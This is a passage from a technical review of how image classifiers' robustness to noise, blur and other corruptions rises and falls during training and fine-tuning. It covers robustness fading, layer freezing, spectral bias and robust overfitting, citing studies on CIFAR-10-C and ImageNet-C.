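
$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given set of weights, so a shift in that direction hardly affects the classifier. With the values Miller and colleagues used in a simulation with 100,000 features, the typical deviation is only 0.05. This argument fails if someone chooses the direction to harm a particular classifier, which is one reason adversarial robustness does not follow clean accuracy.

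Gaussian noise changes the covariance in another way. Noise with standard deviation s adds the same variance s² to every feature, however much that feature varied before. The corrupted accuracy then satisfies

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{corrupted}})}{\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{clean}})} = \sqrt{\frac{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta + s^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2}}$$

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This ratio is the same for every classifier only if all features vary equally and independently on clean images. Otherwise it depends on the weights, and a classifier that relies on features with little natural variation loses the most.

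An invented example with two features makes this concrete. Feature A has an average of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Feature B has much smaller averages, +0.2 and −0.2, but its standard deviation is only 0.1. On clean images, B is the better feature. Used alone, A gives an accuracy of Φ(1), or 84.1%, and B gives Φ(2), or 97.7%. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 changes these to

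$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.25}}\right) = 81.4\% \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.01+0.25}}\right) = 65.3\%$$

The noise is small next to the natural variation in A but five times as large as that in B. A classifier that switches from A to B gains almost 14 points on clean images and loses 16 on noisy ones. Classifiers can also combine the features, and training might change the weights gradually:

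| Weight on A : weight on B | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 84.1% | 81.4% |
| 1 : 1 | 88.4% | 83.6% |
| 1 : 5 | 96.3% | 76.4% |
| 1 : 20 | 98.7% | 68.7% |

The last row has the best possible weights for clean images, so training on clean images would move the classifier towards them. Along the way, accuracy with noise first rises by 2 points and then falls by 15, while clean accuracy rises throughout. The classifier still uses feature A at the end, but it does worse with noise because the noise in B, which now has 20 times the weight, drowns out what A contributes.

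If the noise were proportional to each feature's variation, accuracy on noisy images would again rise with clean accuracy. With noise half as large as each feature's standard deviation, A alone still gives 81.4%, but B alone gives 96.3%, so the better feature on clean images is also the better one on noisy images. Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on real photographs by adding noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, which makes it strong where photographs vary a lot and weak where they vary little. R² was 0.93 for this noise and 0.44 for ordinary Gaussian noise of similar strength. The 0.44 comes from a different set of classifiers than the 0.00 in the table of corruptions. Fine detail in photographs probably corresponds to feature B.

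According to the formula, noise does damage in proportion to ‖θ‖², so a penalty on large squared weights should help. It did in the simulations, where the linear classifiers with the strongest penalty were among the most accurate under noise. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which tends to concentrate the weight on a few features, did not have this benefit.

Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra proposed another explanation in 2020 that does not rely on bell curves. According to Baek and colleagues' summary, they argued that accuracies follow a roughly linear trend when a less accurate classifier is rarely right about an image that a more accurate one gets wrong. Researchers can check this condition within a training run by comparing checkpoints image by image, separately for clean and corrupted images. In the two-feature example, the early classifier would be right and the later one wrong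 on few clean images but many noisy ones.

The Gaussian model covers only two classes and linear classifiers, and Miller and colleagues say that it cannot be used to predict which real corruptions will produce a linear trend. It also does not explain the strong trend for Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C, since large photographs also vary unevenly in fine and broad detail. The model shows how accuracy on noise could peak partway through training, but only if a network comes to rely on robust features before fragile ones. It does not determine that order, so only tests of checkpoints can show whether real networks learn this way.

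## Does robustness appear early in training and then fade?

Yang and colleagues argue that the shallow layers, those nearest the image, become robust to corruptions in the first epochs, and that the rest of standard training gradually removes this robustness, an effect they call "robustness fading". Their experiments provide good evidence that freezing the shallow layers early makes the finished network more accurate on corrupted photographs. There is much less evidence that the network first learns something robust and then loses it, because freezing works at least as well when the shallow layers have apparently learned nothing.

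### Measurements inside the network

Yang and colleagues first studied finished networks, using 50-layer ResNets trained in several ways. They fitted a linear classifier to the outputs of individual layers to measure how accurately those outputs can separate the classes. AugMix and two other training methods narrowed the accuracy gap between clean and corrupted images in the deep layers but hardly changed it in the shallow ones.

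Yang and colleagues then followed an 18-layer ResNet through training. The network has one convolutional layer at the front, called the stem, followed by four stages of layers. Early in training, the weights in the shallow layers changed direction sharply from one step to the next. This shows that those layers were still reorganising, but it doesn't measure their robustness, so they also compared the outputs of each part of the network for clean images and for corrupted copies of the same images.

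Their first measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed as a way to compare networks. Suppose a layer produces a list of numbers for each of n images. The dot products between these lists form an n-by-n table K, in which an entry is large when the layer's outputs for two images are alike. The corrupted copies give a second table, K′. Then

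$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{tr}(KHK'H)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(KHKH)\;\text{tr}(K'HK'H)}}$$

where H subtracts averages and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. CKA is 1 if both tables have the same pattern and near 0 if the patterns are unrelated. In the stem and the first stage, it fell steadily during training, and more steeply at higher severities. In the deeper stages it went up and down without a clear trend.

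The second measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Yang and colleagues estimated it with InfoNCE, which trains a scoring function to match the features of a clean image with those of its corrupted copy among N candidates. If the average loss is L, the mutual information is at least ln N − L. Across four types of corruption, the estimate fell during training for the shallow layers but barely changed for the fourth stage.

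### Similar features and accurate answers

Neither measure uses the correct labels, so neither can show whether a network classifies corrupted images more accurately. A layer that barely changes the image can score well.

An invented example with a single feature shows why. If the feature has variance S on clean images and a corruption adds independent noise of variance N, CKA equals S/(S + N). Suppose each image contains a broad pattern with variance 1 and a fine detail with variance 0.01, and the corruption adds independent noise of variance 0.01 to each. A filter that adds the pattern and the detail has S = 1.01 and N = 0.02, so its CKA is 0.98. A filter that picks out the detail has S = N = 0.01, so its CKA is only 0.5. But if the broad pattern is background brightness and the detail separates cats from dogs, the second filter is much more useful, even on noisy images.

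Standard initialisation draws each weight independently, so a filter in an untrained layer responds equally, on average, to all spatial frequencies. Its output therefore consists mostly of broad patterns, which are the strongest part of a photograph. As training teaches some filters to respond to edges and texture, we expect CKA under noise to fall, whether or not the network gets worse at classifying noisy images.

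Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, showed on CIFAR-10 images that similarity between the input images can inflate CKA. They made two random ResNets by adding large random numbers to every weight of a trained one. In the first layer, the CKA between the two random networks was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a network trained on ImageNet and the same network after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Images with similar pixels still have similar outputs after a random layer, which raised the CKA between the random networks. When Cui and colleagues corrected for this, the CKA fell to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. Yang and colleagues compare one network's outputs for two versions of an image rather than comparing two networks, but the same problem arises because a mildly corrupted photograph still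 has pixels similar to the original's.

Mutual information has a related weakness. Processing two images separately can never increase the information they share, so a layer that passes its input through unchanged gets the highest possible score. A layer that discards irrelevant detail must lose some of this shared information.

CKA can also miss serious damage because it doesn't change when all outputs are multiplied by the same number. If low contrast shrinks a filter's output evenly, CKA for that output is still 1, although the next layer receives a far weaker signal than it did in training. According to *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), CKA also fails to detect changes outside the ten directions in which a layer's outputs vary most.

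Cui and colleagues also tested how well CKA predicts accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. They trained 50 ResNet-18s from different random initializations, chose the most accurate one on corrupted images, and checked whether networks with features more like its own also had more similar accuracy. The rank correlation was only about 0.14, and their correction barely improved it. The networks had nearly equal clean accuracy, which makes a high correlation hard to achieve, and the researchers computed CKA on clean images. Even so, the result gives little reason to infer a fall in accuracy from a fall in CKA.

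The paper does not plot corrupted accuracy against epoch for a standard training run, which would be the obvious check. A network could become steadily more accurate on corrupted images even as its shallow features became more sensitive to corruption, because its deeper layers also improve. Miller and colleagues found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 images corrupted with fog keeps rising with clean accuracy from epoch to epoch.

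### Loss surfaces after freezing

The third experiment comes closer to showing cause and effect. Yang and colleagues took the shallow layers from an early, an intermediate and a late epoch, froze them, and retrained the remaining layers. They plotted how the loss changed as they perturbed the input images. The loss surface was fairly flat with the early shallow layers, meaning that small changes to an image had little effect on the loss, and steeper with the later ones. Since the deeper layers were retrained in every case, the difference seems to come from the shallow layers.

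This kind of flatness measures robustness to mild noise almost directly, but it is less informative about fog or strong blur, which change an image greatly. Pictures of loss surfaces can also mislead. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, plotted the loss for changes in a network's weights instead of its input. One network's surface looked flat along random directions but very steep along directions chosen to raise the loss. Some changes to training made networks more robust to adversarial attack while the surface looked less flat. Yang and colleagues also report numerical measures, but for networks trained with their two interventions. Those networks had smaller increases in loss and smaller gradients than the ordinary network.

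### Freezing and returning the shallow layers

Both interventions divide the network's weights into a shallow part and a deep part. Early-Phase Stabilization (EPS) works as follows:

1. Train the whole network normally until a chosen epoch.
2. From then on, leave the shallow weights exactly as they are.
3. Continue to train the deep weights until the end of the run.

Asymmetric Weight Reversion (AWR) lets the shallow layers train for longer and then takes them back:

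1. Train the whole network normally, and save a copy of the shallow weights at an early epoch.
2. At a later epoch, replace the current shallow weights with the saved copy.
3. Continue training, with a much lower learning rate for the shallow layers and the usual one for the deep layers, which have to adjust to the older features.

Neither EPS nor AWR adds weights to the network or uses corrupted images. A 50-layer ResNet trained for 90 epochs was 39.2% accurate on ImageNet-C. EPS raised this to 42.5% and AWR to 43.1%. Seven competing methods in the same comparison, some with specially designed front layers, scored between 37.5% and 41.4%. AWR reached 46.5% with an improved training recipe, but Yang and colleagues compare that figure with the 39.2% from the basic recipe, so the 7.3-point gain reflects both AWR and the improved recipe.

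The comparison does not include clean accuracy, but Yang and colleagues report it for 50-layer ResNets trained with EPS or AWR in combination with other methods. The table below uses the divided version of mCE, and lower is better.

| Combined with | Clean accuracy: alone | With EPS | With AWR | ImageNet-C mCE: alone | With EPS | With AWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 76.1% | 76.2% | 74.1% | 71.7 | 70.8 | 68.9 |
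| AutoAugment | 76.4% | 74.3% | 74.3% | 73.2 | 70.6 | 69.7 |
| CutMix | 76.9% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 76.9 | 73.4 | 74.1 |
| Label smoothing | 76.6% | 74.5% | 74.7% | 75.2 | 72.7 | 72.6 |
| Dropout | 76.3% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 76.4 | 73.0 | 74.1 |

In nine of the ten combinations, clean accuracy fell by 1.9 to 2.6 points. For a network of this kind, one point of mCE corresponds to roughly 0.8 points of accuracy on corrupted images, so the same nine networks gained about 2 to 3 points on those images, about as much as they lost on clean ones. The exception, AugMix with EPS, lost no clean accuracy but improved by less than one point of mCE.

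The gains are also less consistent on other corruptions. Yang and colleagues tested the same networks on ImageNet-C̄, a benchmark with different corruptions, and six of the ten combinations did slightly worse there than the original method alone.

Results were better on ImageNet-100, a version with 100 classes. EPS and AWR improved the scores of all five network designs on both lists of corruptions, while clean accuracy fell by at most one point and sometimes rose. A Wide ResNet gained the most, as its mCE on the corrupted ImageNet-100 images fell from 88.3 to 72.6 with EPS and 71.8 with AWR. The other four designs improved by 0.9 to 5.7 points.

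The method helped only slightly on real photographs of difficult driving conditions. Yang and colleagues used their networks as the starting point for systems that label every pixel of a driving scene, and tested these systems on photographs taken in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. The average score rose from 42.4 to 42.5 for one system and from 38.9 to 39.6 for the other, though both systems' scores fell slightly in rain.

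Part of the benefit may come from a better match with the stored averages in batch normalisation. If so, the benefit should shrink when a network recomputes those averages during testing. With Tent, which does this, EPS added only 0.1 points and AWR added 0.6 at severity 5 of ImageNet-C. But the gains were between 0.9 and 2.6 points with three other methods that adapt during testing, so the better match can't be the whole explanation.

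None of these benchmarks is CIFAR-10-C, and the results may not carry over to it. Clean accuracy predicts accuracy under Gaussian noise much better on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, so a gradual loss of robustness to noise could matter more on CIFAR-10-C or follow a different course. The first layers of the networks also differ, because ResNets for ImageNet usually begin with large filters and then shrink the image, while those for CIFAR-10 begin with filters three pixels wide and keep the image at full size.

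### What epoch 0 means

If shallow layers learn robust features early and lose them later, the best time to freeze them should be after they learn the features but before they lose them. Yang and colleagues tested this with an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet-100, freezing the layers at epochs ranging from 0 to 40. Every freezing epoch they tried beat standard training, but the gain was largest for the earliest epochs and shrank slightly with later freezing, with no sign that the layers needed time to learn first.

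In the published algorithm, epoch 0 means the network's initial weights, which are random in the basic recipe. The algorithm numbers the first pass 0 and updates the shallow layers only while the pass number is below the freezing epoch, so if the freezing epoch is 0, they never train. Similarly, AWR beat standard training for every saved copy from epoch 0 to epoch 30, and the algorithm saves the epoch 0 copy before the first update. The software might count differently from the printed algorithm. If it freezes the layers at the end of epoch 0, for instance, they would have had one epoch of training.

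If the algorithm is accurate, features learned early can't be the main cause of the gain, because untrained layers provide it too. A simpler explanation is that random shallow layers pass on most of the image without emphasising fine detail, and that training on clean images makes them depend more on that detail. This would account for the gradual decline from epoch 0 and the early peaks in CKA and mutual information. It supports the claim that standard training makes shallow layers more fragile, but not the claim that their robustness "emerges".

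The results for AWR's learning rate fit this explanation. Any rate from 0.000001 to 0.001 worked for the returned layers, but robustness fell sharply at 0.1, the usual starting rate. Yang and colleagues attribute the fall to unstable training. The returned layers could also be going through standard training again at that rate and becoming fragile again.

It may seem odd that a network with random front layers can classify images at all. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, explain how this is possible. They kept every filter wider than one pixel at its random starting values for the whole of training and trained everything else. On CIFAR-10, four designs, including the 50-layer ResNet, lost less than two points of accuracy, while the others they tested lost at least 16. The four successful designs follow their wide filters with one-pixel convolutions, which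 add up the outputs of the previous layer with learned weights. If the random filters are w₁, w₂ and so on, and X is the input, then

$$\sum_j a_j\,(w_j * X) = \Big(\sum_j a_j w_j\Big) * X$$

where * stands for convolution. Adding up the outputs with weights a has the same effect as applying one new filter, the weighted sum of the random ones. With enough random filters, the network can build almost any filter it needs. In practice, normalisation and non-linear functions between the layers complicate this.

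Gavrikov and Keuper then gave a 20-layer ResNet 128 times the usual number of random filters to combine. It reached 91.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.6% for an ordinary one, and was also more accurate under a weak adversarial attack. They think restricting the network to random filters limits overfitting, but caution that the gain in robustness is small and unlikely to survive strong attacks. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) also found that networks with random filters were more robust to adversarial attacks. Neither study tested common corruptions, but both support the idea that leaving filters untrained can itself make a network more robust.

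Frozen layers may also contribute very little. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) found that removing certain layers from a CIFAR-10 network gave similar performance to keeping them at random values. A test of EPS at epoch 0 should therefore include two comparisons: a network without the frozen layers, and one with a fixed blur in their place. If all three networks were equally robust, the benefit would come from keeping the shallow layers simple.

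It would be easy to test on CIFAR-10-C whether robustness fades during training. If accuracy under noise peaked early in several standard runs and then fell by more than the usual difference between runs, that would be direct evidence of fading.

### Do networks learn low frequencies first?

Yang and colleagues mention that early robustness may arise because networks learn simple, low-frequency structure before fine detail, a tendency known as spectral bias. This would make early networks less sensitive to noise. It would also mean that networks learn features in the order that makes accuracy under noise peak partway through training in the two-feature example. However, the main evidence for spectral bias concerns a different kind of frequency.

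In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves, with between 5 and 50 cycles. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fast waves were up to ten times as strong. Randomly changing the trained network's weights damaged its fit to the fast waves much more than its fit to the slow ones. The mathematical explanation is that a network needs large weights to produce rapid changes in its output, and training increases the weights only gradually. They show that the error at frequency k shrinks at a rate no greater than about 1/k^Δ, where Δ is at least 1, so fast waves take longer to learn.

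Here frequency means how quickly the network's output changes as its input changes, which can be completely different from the spatial frequencies the network responds to. For example, a classifier's output could be proportional to the strength of the narrowest stripes in an image. This is a very simple linear function, but it depends entirely on the highest spatial frequency. A preference for simple functions would not stop a network from learning it early. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) notes that researchers often confuse the two meanings.

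Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, studied both kinds of frequency on CIFAR-10. They added a small wave that varied across the space of possible images to the training labels, and recorded whether networks learned it. Networks learned low-frequency waves almost at once but had not learned the highest-frequency ones after 250 epochs, so spectral bias in Rahaman and colleagues' sense occurs in real image classifiers.

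In a further test, the wave depended only on the strength of one pattern of stripes in the image, and networks learned it most easily when the stripes were broad. This is the best evidence that CIFAR-10 networks favour low spatial frequencies, but the cause is uncertain. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suggest that it could be the photographs, which vary most in their broad patterns, or the design of convolutional networks. The 2024 paper also concludes that the data determine which spatial frequencies a network learns first, and that in real photographs these are usually the low ones. But the order can vary, and *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) found that classifiers can come to rely on particular sets of frequencies that include both low and high ones.

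Later training can make a network more sensitive to some image changes and less sensitive to others. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues gradually blended one test image into another and tracked the network's output. As training went on, the output changed more abruptly between images of different classes and more smoothly between images of the same class. Blending images is different from adding noise, so this result doesn't rule out growing sensitivity to noise.

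According to *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), training an 11-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10 made the filters in layers 2 to 6 smoother than their random starting values, but not those in layer 1. This is another reason for caution about attributing fading to a general shift towards fine detail in the shallow layers, since we would then expect the filters in layers 2 and 3 to become less smooth. However, the comparison covers only the start and end of training, so the filters could have been smoother still in between.

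Spectral bias also can't explain why EPS works at epoch 0, since untrained layers have not learned any frequencies. It could still reasonably explain a peak in accuracy under noise, if experiments on checkpoints find one.

### Robustness that arrives late

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, found that robustness to adversarial perturbations appeared late in training and then grew, nearly the opposite of fading. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and attacked it throughout training with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in several small steps that each aim to raise the network's loss. The network began to resist the attack only after about 10,000 training steps, well after its clean accuracy had settled. After about 200,000 steps, it was almost as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones. With batches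 of 128, those points would be about 26 and 512 epochs. Humayun and colleagues call this delayed robustness. It is a form of grokking, in which a network improves on new data long after it has fitted its training data.

Humayun and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of possible images into regions and compute a linear function of the pixels within each one. They counted how many boundaries between regions pass close to an image. The number usually fell at first, rose until the network had fitted the training data, then fell again as the boundaries moved away from the images and gathered where the network switches from one class to another. The network's output then changed more smoothly around each image, which made a small perturbation less likely to change the predicted class. They don't know why the boundaries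 move so late.

Near-equal accuracy on clean and attacked images seems too good a result for ordinary training, since even networks trained specifically to resist attacks on CIFAR-10 still make many errors. PGD relies on the network's gradient, so it can miss damaging perturbations when the gradient has become uninformative. Several earlier defences seemed strong for this reason until researchers tried better attacks.

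Even if the robustness is real, it doesn't show that accuracy on common corruptions rises late in training. Humayun and colleagues left out batch normalisation, which most of the networks discussed here use. When they put it back, delayed robustness disappeared or came much later. The explanation is also based on boundaries within 0.005 of an image in most experiments, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Gaussian noise at severity 1 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.04 × √3,072, or 2.2, which is more than 400 times as far. A network could be very smooth close to each image and still fail on images changed this much.

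### Robust overfitting

The best-documented case of robustness that peaks and then declines comes from adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images instead of clean ones. For each training image x with label y, the program searches for the most damaging perturbation δ within a budget, and then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss ℓ on the result:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

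Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked networks during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. The error on attacked test images reached its lowest point, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting, and they found it in all eight combinations of dataset and attack type they tried. On ImageNet, the error rose from 62.7% to 85.5% for one type of attack. More gradual learning-rate schedules did not prevent robust overfitting.

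The practical lesson was to stop training early. When Rice and colleagues used the best checkpoint from each run, much of the apparent progress in adversarial training since the original method disappeared. With early stopping, the original method had an error of 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% reported for a newer method called TRADES. Stutz and colleagues confirmed the pattern with an 18-layer ResNet, and found that the loss became more sensitive to changes in the weights as overfitting set in. The cause is still unclear. In *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, Xu and Zhang (2026) write that earlier work had not explained it satisfactorily, and propose a mathematical analysis of how the weights change during training.

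Yang and colleagues reasonably cite robust overfitting as a reason to look for fading under corruptions, but the two situations differ. In adversarial training, the network fits attacked versions of its training images so closely that what it learns no longer helps with attacked test images. Standard training includes no corrupted images, so the network can't overfit to them. Any decline on CIFAR-10-C would need another cause, such as growing reliance on features that noise destroys. Rice and colleagues point out that in standard training the loss on clean test images usually keeps improving until the end.

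The tests also differ, because an attacker calculates new perturbations for each checkpoint, while CIFAR-10-C uses the same images at every epoch. A rise in error under attack means that the worst case has become worse. A network can develop new weaknesses that an attacker would find but that fog, blur and random noise rarely expose.

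## What changes when training starts from a pre-trained network?

Many CIFAR-10 classifiers are first trained on a larger dataset, such as ImageNet, and then trained further on CIFAR-10, a step called fine-tuning. Partway through fine-tuning, these networks can be unusually robust for their clean accuracy, but this advantage has usually disappeared by the end. Most of the evidence comes from tests on new photographs, although one study found a similar peak on CIFAR-10-C.

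### A lead that disappears

Andreassen and colleagues took six networks pre-trained on ImageNet, ranging from AlexNet to a wide 50-layer ResNet, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. They replaced each network's last layer with a randomly initialized one with ten outputs, and enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 224 pixels across, the size used in pre-training. For comparison, they trained the same six architectures from random weights for 250 epochs. After every epoch, they measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on the new photographs of CIFAR-10.1. They then calculated effective robustness, which is how far accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 exceeds the level predicted from accuracy on CIFAR-10.

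In all six fine-tuned networks, effective robustness rose, peaked and then gradually vanished. Accuracy on both test sets kept rising, but on the new photographs the networks lost their advantage over other networks with the same clean accuracy. The networks that started from random weights never had a significant advantage.

The pattern hardly depended on the learning rate or the loss function. It also appeared when the researchers trained only the last layer. Damage to pre-trained features can't explain the decline in that case, because the features didn't change. The way the last layer combines them must be enough to produce both the rise and the fall. This process differs from the fading that Yang and colleagues describe in the shallow layers.

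### How much of the peak comes from the measure?

The trend that Andreassen and colleagues fitted to other CIFAR-10 classifiers is

$$\text{logit}(\text{out}) = 0.832\,\text{logit}(\text{in}) - 0.474$$

We can use it to calculate the effective robustness of an ideal network that is equally accurate on both test sets.

| Clean accuracy | Expected on CIFAR-10.1 | Effective robustness of the ideal network |
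|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38.4% | 11.6 points |
| 70% | 55.8% | 14.2 points |
| 80% | 66.4% | 13.6 points |
| 90% | 79.5% | 10.5 points |
| 95% | 87.8% | 7.2 points |
| 98% | 94.1% | 3.9 points |

Even this ideal network's score rises and then falls, because there is less room above the trend when clean accuracy is very high. Andreassen and colleagues noticed this and also expressed each network's score as a share of the ideal network's. The peak disappeared, and the share mostly fell from the start of fine-tuning to the end. The choice of measure therefore largely explains the rise, but not the fall.

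They also point out that mixing two classifiers at random produces effective robustness. Suppose a program tosses a coin for each image and either guesses or uses an ordinary network with 95% clean accuracy. It gets 52.5% right on CIFAR-10 and about 48.9% on CIFAR-10.1. The trend predicts 40.4% on CIFAR-10.1, so the program's effective robustness is 8.5 points, even though it recognises nothing that the ordinary network can't. So a half-trained network with positive effective robustness has not necessarily learned anything special.

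Better evidence that some of these networks differ from others comes from ImageNet. Andreassen and colleagues collected the 4.8% of test images that every standard network in their comparison got wrong. A large network pre-trained on JFT, a private Google collection of 300 million images, classified 10% of them (237 images) correctly at its peak. These images came from 198 classes, and the researchers saw no pattern in them. At that point, the network was also right unusually often on images that more accurate networks got wrong, which violates the condition that Mania and Sra proposed for a linear trend. By the end of fine-tuning, its pattern of mistakes was much like that of the standard networks.

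### What raises the peak, and what fails to preserve it

Larger networks generally had higher peaks, and so did networks pre-trained on larger and more varied datasets. When the researchers varied the share of JFT used in pre-training, the peak rose with the number of images up to 32 million and then levelled off. They suspect it levelled off because every pre-training run had the same number of steps. Adding a second stage of pre-training on ImageNet, after a first stage on a larger version with 14 million images, lowered the peak by about one point. The smallest network in one family was an exception to both trends. It had its highest peak after pre-training on the smallest dataset, and the researchers don't know why.

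The choice of fine-tuning images also affects robustness. Andreassen and colleagues used a published difficulty score to select the 5,000 easiest and 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 training images, and compared fine-tuning on each set with fine-tuning on 5,000 random images. The hardest images gave the highest effective robustness but lower clean accuracy than random ones. The same was true of networks trained from random weights. One possible reason is that CIFAR-10.1 contains more difficult images than CIFAR-10, so hard training images resemble its images more closely. If so, there is little reason to expect the same benefit on images that are difficult because of noise.

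None of the attempts to keep the lead until the end worked:

- The researchers mixed ImageNet images into fine-tuning so that the network would not forget them. Without this, an 18-layer ResNet's ImageNet accuracy had fallen from 69% to 39% by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. With it, the network still scored 63% at the end, but its effective robustness disappeared anyway.
- They kept the original ImageNet output layer and matched its classes to the ten in CIFAR-10, with and without extra ImageNet images.
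- They penalised changes to that output layer. A weak penalty made no difference, and a strong one kept the network from reaching high clean accuracy.
- They gradually removed the easy images until only 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 hard ones remained. Switching a finished network to hard images did raise its effective robustness, but its clean accuracy fell.

The first result is the most informative because it shows that remembering the old task isn't enough. Stopping training at the peak doesn't give the highest accuracy on new photographs, because that accuracy is still rising at that point.

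Miller and colleagues found the same end point on CIFAR-10.2. Their fine-tuned networks were more accurate than networks trained from random weights, but lay on the same line relating CIFAR-10 accuracy to CIFAR-10.2 accuracy. They also tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning, allowing only answers that corresponded to the ten classes. These networks lay on a different line, closer to equal accuracy on both test sets. Part of the usual drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from fitting CIFAR-10's particular selection of images, and part from CIFAR-10.2 being harder.

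### Evidence from CIFAR-10-C

Andreassen and colleagues left out synthetic shifts such as CIFAR-10-C because they considered natural shifts more realistic. They also noted that several methods that help with synthetic shifts don't help with natural ones. Their curves therefore give no direct evidence about robustness to noise, blur or fog.

Merlin, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers*, tracked accuracy on CIFAR-10-C while fine-tuning a 12-layer vision transformer, pre-trained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to combine, instead of sliding small filters across the image. Clean accuracy rose during training, but accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at severities 3, 4 and 5 peaked in the early epochs and then fell before levelling off. They saw the same pattern with CIFAR-100, a similar dataset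 with 100 classes.

The fading here is stronger than on CIFAR-10.1, because accuracy itself fell. Stored batch-normalisation averages can't be the cause either, since vision transformers normally use a kind of normalisation that calculates its values afresh for each image.

The measurements are rough, however. At each severity, Merlin and colleagues tested 1,000 random images out of the 150,000 for the 15 main corruptions. With a sample that size, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. They give the result only as a graph and don't separate the corruptions, so the fall could be due to chance. They also list a clean accuracy of 98% for the same architecture trained from random weights, compared with 97% for the fine-tuned network. This is surprising because vision transformers usually need far more training images than CIFAR-10 contains.

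The study mainly examined how the layers change. For each layer, the researchers searched for altered images that produced almost the same output as the originals before fine-tuning, then checked whether the outputs still matched after fine-tuning. They counted a mismatch as forgetting. Forgetting in the later layers peaked in the same early epochs as accuracy on high-severity corruptions. So the network was most robust when those layers had moved furthest from their pre-trained state, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fine-tuning slowly wore away robust pre-trained features.

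Merlin and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.78 between accuracy on corrupted images and how unevenly forgetting was spread across the layers. They chose this measure from 352 candidates and corrected for that number, but neighbouring epochs of one run are not independent, so the tiny p-value overstates the evidence. The relationship held over the first 20 epochs of runs with different learning rates and image alterations, but not when they trained with Adam, a method that adjusts the step size for each weight.

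More recent work that fine-tunes on CIFAR-10 mostly tests only the finished network, which cannot show whether robustness peaked early in training. For example, Da Silva and colleagues started from ImageNet weights in their study of compression, and *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 50-layer ResNet for 20 epochs before testing it on CIFAR-10-C.

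### Other ways of fine-tuning, and other shifts

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked the robustness of a vision transformer under seven fine-tuning strategies, including training every weight, training only the last layer, and several methods that add or adjust a small number of weights. To test robustness, they fine-tuned on one type of image, such as clip art, and tested on others, such as photographs or sketches. Accuracy on the other types rose and then levelled off, with only a slight decline after convergence. Average accuracy at the peak was highest when they trained every weight (73%) and lowest when they trained only the last layer (61%).

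Li and colleagues conclude that this kind of robustness closely follows accuracy. That fits the results on CIFAR-10.1, where accuracy on the new photographs also rose while effective robustness disappeared. Li and colleagues didn't calculate effective robustness, and they left corrupted images for future work.

Adversarial robustness did peak and then fall. On Caltech-256, a dataset of photographs in 256 classes, accuracy under attack reached about 25% after roughly 400 steps and ended near 10%. The researchers could see the peak because they tested every 50 steps at first. One epoch of CIFAR-10 takes 782 steps with batches of 64, so testing only once per epoch could miss such a peak.

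The choice of fine-tuning method may matter more for corruptions. *MoPET* (2026) compares several methods on corrupted medical images. LoRA and BOFT, which adjust the existing weights in restricted ways, lost the least accuracy. Training every weight lost more, and AdaptFormer, which adds small side branches to the network, lost the most, with a median drop of 19.3 points.

Pre-training on more data does not always make a network more robust after fine-tuning. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that had first learned to match web images with their captions and then trained on ImageNet. The researchers fine-tuned these networks again on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. A network pre-trained on two billion images fell from 63.0% to 41.8% on ImageNet-C, while one pre-trained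 on 14 million labelled images rose from 66.5% to 69.7%. ImageNet-C is made from the same photographs, which probably helps explain the second network's gain and makes the first network's loss more surprising.

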